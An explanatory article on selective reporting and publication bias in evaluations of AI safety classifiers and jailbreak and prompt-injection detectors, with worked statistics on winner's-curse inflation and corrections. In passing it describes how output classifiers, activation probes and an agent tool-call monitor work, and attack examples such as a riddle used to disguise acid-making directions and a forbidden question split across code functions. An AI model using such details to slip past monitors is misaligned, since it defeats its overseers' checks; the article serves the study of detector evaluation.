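# Selective reporting and publication bias in evaluations of AI safety classifiers and attack detectors

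## What are safety classifiers and attack detectors, and what counts as selective reporting?

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts to an AI system, or the system's responses, as safe or unsafe. A classifier that a company uses to block content is usually called a guardrail. An attack detector is a classifier that flags attempts to misuse or hijack an AI system. Two common targets are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do something it was trained to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or file for an AI agent to read and obey.

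Developers publish test scores for these systems, and other people use the scores to decide which system to install or build on. A score can overstate how well a system works even when every number in the paper is correct. A team may have trained twenty versions of its detector and reported only the best one, which is called selective reporting. Other teams may have tried the same idea, failed, and never written it up, which is called publication bias. Medical researchers have long worried about both problems, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

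### What the systems read and what they decide

Some classifiers read only the user's prompt. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which anyone can download, checks a request before it reaches the main model. Its developers wrote a set of rules, which they call a constitution, and trained the classifier to return a label that combines a verdict with a category of harm. For benchmark tests, they reduce the label to safe or unsafe.

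A prompt classifier cannot catch harm that shows up only in the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an "exchange classifier" for Anthropic's models. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches as the main model writes it, using the prompt as context. The context matters because an attacker can ask for a disguised answer. In one of their examples, the user poses a riddle about "winter's breath" and the model replies with directions for making hydrochloric acid, phrased to look innocent to anyone who has not seen the riddle.

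Other detectors work on the main model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes at each layer for each word or piece of a word. A probe is a small model trained on those numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put such probes into the public version of Gemini. The probes need little extra computation because Gemini computes the activations anyway. A probe turns the activations into a single score, and a high enough score triggers a countermeasure.

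Agents need a different kind of check because they act as well as write, by issuing tool calls such as a command to delete a file or fetch a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether each risky tool call by the company's programming agent may run. Routine steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the classifier. It reads only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

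Flags from different classifiers have different consequences, so an error rate that is tolerable for one classifier can be unacceptable for another. When the tool-call classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to proceed. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a flagged question goes to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology. Cunningham and colleagues also use a classifier that needs little compute, and its flag doesn't directly affect the user because it only sends the exchange to a classifier that needs more.

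The definition of harm also varies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard covers two models that take a written policy along with the content and label the content under that policy. Such a model can correctly label the same text safe under one policy and unsafe under a stricter one.

### The basic metrics

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are hostile. It flags 90 of the hostile prompts and 45 of the harmless ones.

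| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of hostile prompts that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Some developers instead report the false-negative rate, the share of hostile prompts that the detector misses, which is 10% here. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

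F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

A harmonic mean is close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other. Accuracy, however, can be high even for a useless detector. The detector in the table labels 94.5% of prompts correctly, but one that never flags anything would still label 90% correctly.

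Precision and F1 depend on the share of hostile prompts in the test set, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. If the same detector is used on a service where 100 prompts in 100,000 are hostile, it still flags 90 of them and 5% of the harmless prompts, which now means 4,995 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to under 2%, and F1 from 0.77 to about 0.03. An F1 from a test set that is half hostile therefore gives little idea of the F1 in ordinary use.

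All the counts in the table also depend on a threshold. Most detectors first compute a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for the detector to flag the input. The operating point is the chosen threshold together with the recall and false-positive rate that follow from it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set the threshold, which is to choose a maximum false-positive rate α, score a collection of harmless prompts, and use the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With α at 5% and 900 harmless prompts, the threshold falls between the 45th and 46th highest scores.

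Other teams set the threshold differently. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimizes a weighted sum of both error rates, with most weight on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues aimed for their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That target is fifty times stricter than a 5% budget. The choice can be as much about policy as statistics. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked nearly all biology questions, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless.

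Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so its recall depends on the threshold chosen. The tool-call classifier has a similar trade-off. Its quick first stage is tuned to block when in doubt, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for both together. On a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, adding the second stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

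AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hostile item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AUROC as a summary of how well the scores separate two groups "without committing to any threshold".

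The table limits the AUROC to a range but does not determine its exact value. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a hostile prompt with a harmless one. In 90 × 855 = 76,950 of those pairs, the hostile prompt scored above the threshold and the harmless one below it, so the order is right. In 10 × 45 = 450 pairs, the order is wrong. In the remaining 12,600, both prompts fall on the same side of the threshold, and the counts do not show which scored higher. The AUROC must therefore lie between 76,950/90,000 = 0.855 and 89,550/90,000 = 0.995.

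Conversely, and worse, a detector with a high AUROC can miss every attack at the false-positive rate an operator needs. Suppose nine of the 900 harmless prompts (1%) score above every hostile prompt, and the rest score below every hostile prompt. The AUROC is 0.99, but an operator who can accept a false-positive rate of only 0.5% must set the threshold among those nine, where the detector catches no attacks. This is why Tehabsim and colleagues want recall at a stated, low false-positive rate as the main measure, with AUROC reported beside it.

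Several commercial guardrails return a verdict but no score, so nobody outside the company can compute an AUROC for them. For this reason, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails using only recall, false-positive rate and F1. Evaluators can still face a threshold choice when a guardrail returns only labels. The guardrail in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a label between safe and unsafe for potentially controversial content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) had to treat that label as either safe or unsafe, and counted it as unsafe, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold.

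### Selective reporting, publication bias and spin

Selective reporting means choosing which results of a study to publish or emphasize based on how they came out. For example, a team that drops a benchmark after seeing a poor score is reporting selectively, while dropping it before running it only narrows the study.

A detector study offers at least five places to do this.

- **Model.** The team trains several designs and reports the winner. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, give two examples from cancer research. One study had planned five algorithms and reported two. Another had planned four and reported only the one its authors called most robust.
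- **Seed.** A seed is the number that starts the random steps of training, and the same design trained from two seeds gives two somewhat different detectors. Kramár and colleagues train from many seeds on purpose, to find a probe that fits better, and they tell the reader so. A paper that gave only the best seed's score and left out the number of tries would be reporting selectively.
- **Threshold.** The team looks at the test results under several thresholds and prints the most flattering operating point.
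- **Metric.** The same detector may look excellent by AUROC, fair by F1 and poor by recall at a low false-positive rate. The paper leads with the first.
- **Benchmark.** The team runs six public test sets and the paper shows four.

It is reasonable to test several detectors and deploy the one that scores highest, but on average that score overestimates the detector's true performance. Every test score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores tends to reflect good luck as well as good performance. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

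Publication bias distorts a literature when whole studies are published or left unpublished because of their results. An author may not write up a detector that performed worse than an older method, a reviewer may reject the paper as uninteresting, or a company may keep the result private. The literature as a whole can then be too optimistic even if each published study is complete and candid. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, on the diagnosis of appendicitis, also distinguishes publication bias from selective reporting within a study. Models with striking results are easier to publish, and within a single study the authors can still emphasise the most favourable metric or data split.

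Spin concerns how results are worded. Dhiman and colleagues adopt an older definition of it as "a way to distort science reporting without actually lying", and add that it can be unintentional. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* sorted the definitions in 35 earlier reports into four groups, including conclusions more favourable than the results and extrapolation beyond what a study tested. Some writers use the word more broadly; *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, for example, treats selective reporting of outcomes as one type of spin. The narrower sense is more useful for detectors because it separates overconfident wording, which readers can check against the reported numbers, from missing results, which they can't check.

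A hypothetical study shows how all three can occur together. A team trains four designs of a prompt-injection detector from five seeds each, for a total of twenty detectors. It tests them all on the table's 1,000 prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best detector catches 90 of the 100 hostile prompts, and the median detector catches 84. The team then runs the best detector on two more benchmarks, each with 100 hostile prompts, where it catches 78 and 55. On the first benchmark, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.97, but it catches only 41 hostile prompts at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%.

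The paper reports the 90, the 78 and the AUROC but omits the other nineteen detectors, the 55 and the 41. This is selective reporting by model, seed, benchmark and threshold at once. The paper also describes its detection as "robust" in the title and its detector as ready for deployment in the abstract. These claims are spin, because even the two reported benchmark results differ by 12 points, and an AUROC cannot show how many attacks a deployed detector would miss. Two other groups have run much the same experiment, and their typical detectors caught 66 and 69 of 100 hostile prompts, no better than an existing tool. Neither group wrote a paper, which is an example of publication bias.

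A literature search will find one study, which reports a recall of 90%. The typical detector across all three groups had a recall of (84 + 66 + 69)/3 = 73%. Yet every number in the paper is true. Anyone who downloads the winning detector and repeats the published test will get 90% again, so that check would not reveal a problem.

### Other reasons why a score may not hold up

Selective reporting determines which scores readers see. A score may also fail to hold up for other reasons, which would remain even if the team had published results for all twenty detectors on every benchmark.

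- **Leaked test data.** If the test prompts, or close copies of them, were among the training data, the detector may recognize them from memory, which is why Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on new prompts as well as on public ones.
- **A changed population of inputs.** Users may send prompts unlike those in the test, such as the very long inputs that Kramár and colleagues worried about when they had trained their probes on short ones.
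- **An attacker who adapts.** People who know or guess how a detector works will look for prompts that it misses, for instance by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, as attackers did against an earlier version of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe.
- **Wrong labels.** The labels that decide what counts as a correct flag may themselves be mistaken, and Tehabsim and colleagues kept two well-known benchmarks out of their main results after checking the labels by hand and finding that they did not reliably track real harm.

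## How much does picking the best of several models inflate its score, and can a study correct for it?

A team that tests 20 equally good detectors on 200 hostile prompts and reports only the best one will, on average, overstate that detector's recall by about 5 percentage points. The size of the overstatement depends on how many detectors the team tried, how many prompts it used and how alike the detectors are. There are several statistical ways to correct for it, but nearly all need information about the detectors the team didn't pick.

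### Where the inflation comes from

Suppose each of a team's detectors would catch exactly 80% of all the hostile prompts it could ever meet. That is its true recall. The recall that the team measures will differ a little, because 200 prompts are only a sample. The standard error gives the typical size of the difference:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

Luck raises a single detector's score about as often as it lowers it. The higher of two equally good detectors' scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, but the gap can never be negative, so the higher score is inflated by half the typical gap. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, this inflation is 0.56 standard errors, or 1.6 points.

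The same reasoning extends to any number of detectors. The highest of k scores stays below some value only if all k scores do, and the chance of that is F^k, where F is the chance for one detector. With 20 detectors, the chance that none of them scores above 0.80 is about 0.5^20, or one in a million. The average of the highest score then works out as

true recall + d × standard error

where d depends only on k. It is 1.16 for 5 detectors, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

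| Detectors tried | Average excess, 200 hostile prompts | Average excess, 2,000 hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |

(An exact calculation with whole numbers of prompts gives slightly smaller figures.)

Inflation grows slowly as a team tries more detectors, with an increase from 20 to 100 adding less than 2 points. Adding prompts has a larger effect, in the direction of less inflation, but it also has diminishing returns. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so a team needs four times as many to halve the inflation.

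### What makes it larger or smaller

The table's figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent, which they rarely are when all the detectors are tested on the same prompts. A sample with many hard prompts lowers every score, which gives no detector an advantage. Inflation comes only from luck that differs between detectors, so if the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, and the best of 20 gains 2.6 points instead of 5.3.

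A correlation of 0.75 means the detectors behave very much alike. Two detectors with 80% recall would disagree on about 64 of the 200 prompts if their errors were independent, but on only 16 if the correlation were 0.75. A team should count the disagreements in its own results before assuming that the correlation is high.

The inflation is also smaller when the detectors differ in true performance, because more of the winner's lead then comes from being better. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winning score was too high by 1.2 points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won and the inflation fell below 0.01 points.

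Most sets of candidates fall between those cases. Suppose the true recall of the 20 detectors varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the standard error. The best score will then be about 7.5 points above the group's average. Half of that lead comes from higher true recall, and the other half, 3.7 points, is luck that will not carry over to new prompts.

Recall depends only on the hostile prompts, which are often scarce. If only 50 of the 10,000 prompts in a test set are hostile, the standard error of recall is 5.7 points, and the best of 20 equally good detectors is expected to score about 10 points above its true recall by chance. Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions is about this small, so it would be a poor basis for choosing among 20 versions of the tool-call classifier.

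### The inflation on public leaderboards

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect in 14 public language-model benchmarks. These cover skills such as programming and customer service, not safety, but the same method would work for detectors if hostile prompts replaced the tasks.

The method starts from a table with one row for each task and one column for each model. A program draws some of the rows at random, with replacement, so the same row can come up twice. It ranks the models on the drawn rows and notes which came first. It then subtracts that model's score on the full table from its score in the draw, which shows how much the draw flattered the winner. The adjustment is the average over 5,000 draws, rescaled:

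adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the draw − the same model's score on all N tasks)

Here m is the number of rows in each draw. Because the program draws whole rows, models that tend to fail on the same tasks still do so in every draw. The adjustment therefore accounts for correlated errors without requiring an estimate of the correlation.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap, and usually m equals N. When models score nearly the same, the gaps between them are mostly noise, but the ordinary bootstrap treats those gaps as real. The winner then changes too rarely from draw to draw, and the adjustment comes out too small. Xu and colleagues therefore set m to N^0.9, which gives 268 rows out of 500. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh the small gaps, and the factor √(m/N) then brings the result back to the noise level of the full table. Xu and colleagues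 repeat the calculation for every rank, since a model in third place may also be there partly by luck.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix 500 real software problems. A February 2026 snapshot ranked 173 models, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The adjustment lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The simple formula for equal models with independent errors would lower them by about 4.9 points. The actual adjustment was smaller because many of the 173 models were too weak to compete for first place, and the leaders tended to fail on the same tasks.

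An inflation of 0.9 points still matters if competing models have close scores. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The same draws show how uncertain the order is. The top three models on the leaderboard came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws, with ties split equally. Xu and colleagues also gave each model an interval covering the middle 80% of its ranks across the draws. For both of the top two models, it ran from 1 to 6. They then went down the leaderboard, adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it shared at least one rank. The top tier had 13 models, or 29 with 99% intervals.

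Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The two largest adjustments were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On one of these, a test of following instructions, the leader's score dropped from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of the 81 models shared the top tier. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. A small adjustment does not guarantee a clear winner, since two models shared the top tier even on the benchmark with the smallest adjustment, which had 988 tasks.

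To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the best model on one half, and scored it on the other. Averaged across the benchmarks, the best model's score on the first half was 2.4 points too high. After adjustment, the average error was 0.7 points. The adjustment was less accurate on some benchmarks. It removed only 4.6 of the 7.8 excess points on the instruction-following test, and it removed 5.9 points on a 50-task customer-service test where the excess was 4.4.

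The adjustment can also be too large when one model is clearly best. In the two-model simulation with a 10-point gap, there was almost nothing to correct, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average. Smaller draws make this overcorrection worse. Choosing the draw size, m, is a judgment call, and among the exponents from 0.4 to 0.9, the paper's choice gave the smallest adjustment on every benchmark.

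For detectors, the assumption most likely to fail is that the tasks are independent. Attack test sets often contain many prompts built from one template, which a detector may catch or miss together. SWE-bench Verified has a similar structure, because its 500 problems come from only 12 software projects. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between problems from the same project, the adjustment hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to 4. On a benchmark of telephone-support tasks, grouping the tasks by type raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. A team with 200 prompts from ten templates should resample templates as well as single prompts.

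The results also give a rough guide to test set size. For contenders like those on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the winner's expected inflation below 1 point takes about 630 tasks. Keeping it below half a point takes about 2,500, and keeping it below a tenth of a point takes about 63,000.

### Estimating the winner's true score

The simplest remedy is to choose the detector on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second, so the second score is right on average, no matter how many detectors the team tried. This works only if both sets come from the same population of inputs and the team doesn't use the new scores to choose again.

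New hostile prompts can be expensive, so teams often split the ones they have, using some to choose a detector and the rest to measure its performance. Both steps are less reliable with fewer prompts. Suppose one detector has a true recall of 84% and another 80%, with independent errors. A team that compares them on 200 prompts will choose the worse one about 15% of the time. If it reserves half of those prompts for the final measurement, that rises to about 23%, and the final score has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

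*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the overestimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong model. Suppose the chosen detector scores 86% but has a true recall of 80%, while the best candidate has a true recall of 84%. The score is 6 points above the chosen detector's true recall and 2 points above the best candidate's. The other 4 points are the recall the team lost by choosing the wrong detector, which decision theorists call regret. Correcting the score can't recover that loss. Splitting the data makes the score less biased but tends to increase the regret.

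Cross-fitting partly solves this problem. The team chooses a model on the first half of the data and measures its score on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this was the best way to remove the bias when the candidates were equally good, though its confidence intervals could be too narrow in small samples. In a detector study, the team may also choose a different detector on each half, in which case the average doesn't measure the performance of either one.

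Nested cross-validation goes further by repeating the whole search. The team divides its data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. It trains all 20 designs on the other four, compares them using cross-validation within those four parts, and keeps the best. It tests that winner on the part it set aside, then repeats the process with each of the other parts set aside in turn. The prompts used to test a detector therefore play no part in choosing it.

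Nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the procedure "train these 20 designs and keep the best", not of the detector the team will release. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2023) makes this objection to cross-validation in general, since it averages over models trained on different data. The method also takes a lot of compute. With five outer and five inner parts, 20 designs need 500 training runs before the team trains its final detector. Someone who is comparing 20 finished guardrails and cannot retrain them cannot use it.

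Another approach is to keep all the data and pull the scores towards their average, which statisticians call shrinkage or empirical Bayes. To decide how far to pull them, the team compares the spread of the observed scores with the spread that noise alone would produce. Suppose 20 scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each has a standard error of 2.8 points. The observed variance is 16, and noise accounts for about 8 of it, so about half of each detector's distance from the average is probably luck. Halving that distance shrinks a best score of 85% to 82.5%.

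Shrinkage needs no extra prompts or training, but it assumes the true recalls come from a single bell-shaped distribution. If one detector is far better than the rest, shrinkage will underestimate its recall. With only a few candidates, the estimate of that distribution's spread is unreliable.

Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true score. For one correction, they used repeated splitting only to estimate the inflation, then subtracted that estimate from the winner's score on the full set.

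| Correction to the top score | Average error left | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Smaller-draw bootstrap | +0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Repeated splitting | +0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Shrinkage did poorly, probably because the 173 models differed so widely that the method treated nearly all the variation as real, including the small gaps at the top. The last column matters more to someone with only one leaderboard. Even the best method left a typical error of about 1.5 points, because correcting for selection cannot remove the ordinary noise of a finite test.

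### Lower bounds that allow for the search

Someone deciding whether to install a detector may care less about the best estimate of its recall than about how low the recall could be, which a study can report as a lower confidence bound. The method for computing a one-sided 95% bound puts it above the true recall in at most 5% of studies.

Take a best score of 0.85 among 20 detectors on 200 hostile prompts. The standard error at that score is 0.025. If the team ignores the other 19 detectors, the bound is

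0.85 − 1.645 × 0.025 = 0.808

The team could then claim 95% confidence that the winner's recall is above 0.80, even though luck alone could explain its score of 0.85. The first table shows that the best of 20 detectors with a true recall of exactly 0.80 would score about 0.853. If all 20 are equal and their errors are independent, the best one's naive lower bound will be above its true recall in 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of studies instead of 5%.

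The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. Each of the 20 bounds may fail 0.25% of the time, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. If all 20 bounds hold, the winner's must hold too, whichever detector wins. The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.807:

0.85 − 2.807 × 0.025 = 0.779

The claim of a recall above 0.80 no longer holds. Both figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly too favorable for high proportions. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.804 and 0.766.

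The Bonferroni correction requires only the number of candidates, and it works however their errors are correlated. But when the detectors are alike, its bound is lower than necessary, because 20 near-copies don't have 20 independent chances of a lucky score.

Rink and Brannath designed a bound that accounts for similarity between models. A team using it first narrows its candidates to a promising few on separate validation data, then tests all of those on the evaluation set. A program then resamples the evaluation set thousands of times. For each resample, it calculates how unusually high each model's score is for that model and records the most extreme result. The distribution of these extremes shows how much chance tends to favor the luckiest model. Nearly identical models tend to score unusually high in the same resamples, so including them raises the extremes only a little.

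A second step, called bootstrap tilting, turns this into a lower bound. The program gives more weight to the cases that the winner got wrong, which lowers the winner's weighted score. It continues until a result as good as the observed one would be only just plausible, after allowing for the luck involved in picking the best of several models. The weighted score at that point is the lower bound.

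The method needs only the models' predictions and the correct labels, and it works for AUROC as well as accuracy. It assumes that the evaluation cases are independent draws from the population of interest. It fails if the selected model makes no mistakes, because there are no errors to reweight. Rink and Brannath suggest an exact binomial bound for that case. In their simulations, with evaluation sets of 50 to 150 cases, the bounds held at least as often as the stated confidence level and were sometimes slightly too conservative.

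They also tried the new bound on a set of breast-cancer records, with 175 cases for evaluation. Twelve models reached the final test, and the best had an accuracy of 96.0%. The new method gave a lower bound of 92.0%, while a Wilson bound with a correction close to Bonferroni's was 90.1%. If the team had sent only one model to the final test, its Wilson bound would have been 92.8%. With the new method, a team can therefore compare a dozen similar models on the final test and lower the bound by less than one percentage point.

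Bonferroni also widens the winner's interval to account for candidates that never had a chance of winning. The "zoom correction" from Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) corrects mainly for the serious contenders, and its interval approaches the uncorrected one when one candidate is far ahead. It needs no assumption about how the errors are correlated.

The simplest form of this method, however, would rarely help a detector study of this size. Zrnic and Fithian show that its lower limit is the same as Bonferroni's unless the worst candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. That margin is 7.6 points for a two-sided 95% interval in the example above, so the worst of the 20 detectors would need a recall below about 0.55 to make any difference. Versions of one design will usually have recalls much closer together than that.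 A team that knows the joint distribution of the errors can use a stronger form of the method, which helps most when the errors are highly correlated.

### Conditioning on the win

Conditional inference accounts for the study having picked the detector with the highest score. Because the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, it follows a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. Researchers then find the true values that would make the observed score plausible under this shortened curve.

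In the example, suppose the runner-up scored 0.80. The conditional 95% lower bound for the winner is then about 0.801, close to the naive 0.808, because a 5-point lead is hard to explain by luck. If the runner-up instead scored 0.845, one prompt behind, and the standard error stays fixed, the bound falls to about 0.47. Once we know the winner scored above 0.845, its score of 0.85 provides almost no information about its true recall. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that these intervals have infinite length on average.

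Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed a hybrid method as a remedy in *Inference on Winners* (2024), and Berman and colleagues describe and test it. The method uses a small part of the permitted error, such as a tenth, to build a wide interval that covers all the candidates at once, then applies the conditional method inside that interval. In the example, the lower limit could not fall below about 0.76, however close the runner-up was.

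The hybrid method assumes normal errors and a known or well-estimated covariance between the scores. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, it was too cautious with normal data, but with success-or-failure outcomes its confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. This problem could also affect detector studies, because a detector either catches a prompt or misses it. Berman and colleagues' own method, which reweights the observed outcomes and uses a stricter cutoff when the top options are nearly tied, did better on such data. But they developed it for experiments in which each option has its own participants, and detectors are usually tested on the same prompts.

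Conditional methods also give a stronger guarantee than the bounds in the previous section. A Bonferroni bound holds in 95% of all studies, but it may fail more often in studies where one particular detector, perhaps a mediocre one, wins. A conditional bound holds in 95% of those studies too. Someone about to install a particular detector has reason to want this stronger guarantee, while someone who wants to know about "the winner of our yearly comparison" can accept the weaker one.

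Some recent methods shorten the intervals by making the choice partly random, so that it depends less on luck in the data. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add random noise to each score before picking the highest. With 20 detectors and a moderate setting, their formula shortens the margin of a 95% interval from 3.0 to 2.6 standard errors. But the noise has an average size of 6.5 standard errors, or about 18 points of recall in the running example, so the choice is nearly random unless one detector is far ahead.

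Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, choose a candidate at random, with much better odds for higher scores. They set the amount of randomness by how much loss in score the user will accept. Because they know the exact probability of each choice, they can correct for the selection without truncating the distribution. In their simulations with success-or-failure data, the older conditional intervals were 70% longer than theirs when the candidates were close and 19% longer when they were well separated. The chosen candidates scored nearly as well as the true top scorers.

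A team that uses such a method may have to release a detector that did not rank first. It also has to make the random draw only once and keep the result, because redrawing until its preferred detector wins would inflate the score again.

### When readers do not know how many models a team tried

All of these calculations require information about the losing candidates. The bootstrap of Xu and colleagues uses every model's result on every task, while shrinkage and the zoom correction use all the scores. Conditional inference needs at least the runner-up's score, and Bonferroni needs only the number of candidates.

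If a paper reports one detector with a recall of 0.85 on 200 hostile prompts, a reader can't tell which of these rows applies:

| Detectors the team tried | Bonferroni 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 0.779 |
| 100 | 0.767 |

The published score and its standard error are the same in every row, so no formula can recover the number of attempts from them. A paper that reports four of 20 tested detectors can be more misleading than one that reports a single detector, because readers may correct for four and assume that is enough.

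Even an honest count can be too low if it leaves out abandoned training runs, alternative seeds or alternative thresholds whose test results the team looked at. A complete count is also not enough once a team uses test results to design its next version, because the Bonferroni correction assumes that the list of candidates was fixed before the test. If a team built its twentieth detector only because of what the first 19 got wrong on these same 200 prompts, it has in effect used the test set for training. Xu and colleagues say that their adjustment does not cover selective reporting or this kind of repeated submission.

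Testing the chosen detector on new prompts gives an unbiased score, however many detectors the team tried, but only if the team commits to publishing the result before seeing it. Reporting only the best of five such tests would inflate the score again, because the team would be selecting among test sets instead of detectors.

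## Which choices let a detector study report its most favourable result?

The random seed, reference data, network layer, threshold, metric, judge and benchmark can each change a detector's headline score while the method stays the same. Some made little difference in the studies that tested them, but others can move a result from complete failure to complete success. Most of the evidence shows only that researchers could have picked a flattering result. The clearest cases of actual selection are GuardNet and Qwen3Guard, whose developers disclosed that they had used test results to choose the settings for their reported scores.

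### Random seeds and reference data

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe a jailbreak detector called MTK. It keeps a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At every layer of the language model, it ranks the bank's entries by how close their activations are to a new prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless entries rank. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts then flags any prompt with an unusual series of ranks. Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.940 over ten attacks on four language models.

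In the released code, one random seed determines which prompts enter the bank, which attack prompts the test uses and how the anomaly detector is built. The code sets a different seed for each language model: 27 for Llama-2, 143 for Llama-3, 47 for Mistral and 56 for Vicuna.

Tehabsim and colleagues examined these seeds in a larger study of four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They tested MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on the same four language models against twelve families of published jailbreaks. For MTK, they ran seeds 0 to 49, plus the released seed when it fell outside that range, and ranked the runs by mean AUROC. The released seed ranked first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second for Llama-2.

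If someone had picked the four seeds without regard to their scores, the chance of doing this well would be

2/50 × 1/51 × 1/50 × 1/51 ≈ 1 in 3.3 million

That figure assumes the second place had to be on Llama-2. If it could be on any of the four models, the chance of a result at least this good is about 1 in 1.3 million.

Luck is therefore a very poor explanation, but the calculation can't show what happened instead. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the code has these seeds. Somebody may have searched for seeds with high scores, or chosen them by another measure that tends to rise with AUROC. The seeds also come from a September 2026 version of the code, whereas the article by Zhang and colleagues reports averages over three runs. The ranking is strong evidence that the released seeds are unusually favourable, but it doesn't show that the article's averages came from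 a search.

Mean AUROC varied little between seeds, so choosing the best seed could not have raised it much. Recall for single attack families varied far more. With Mistral and a false-positive rate of 5%, MTK's recall for the SAA family ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the seed. The released seed gave 100%, while the median was 30%. Every seed left at least one sizeable family with recall below 20%, so a paper could not have hidden all the gaps through its choice of seed, though it could have done so by reporting only a few families.

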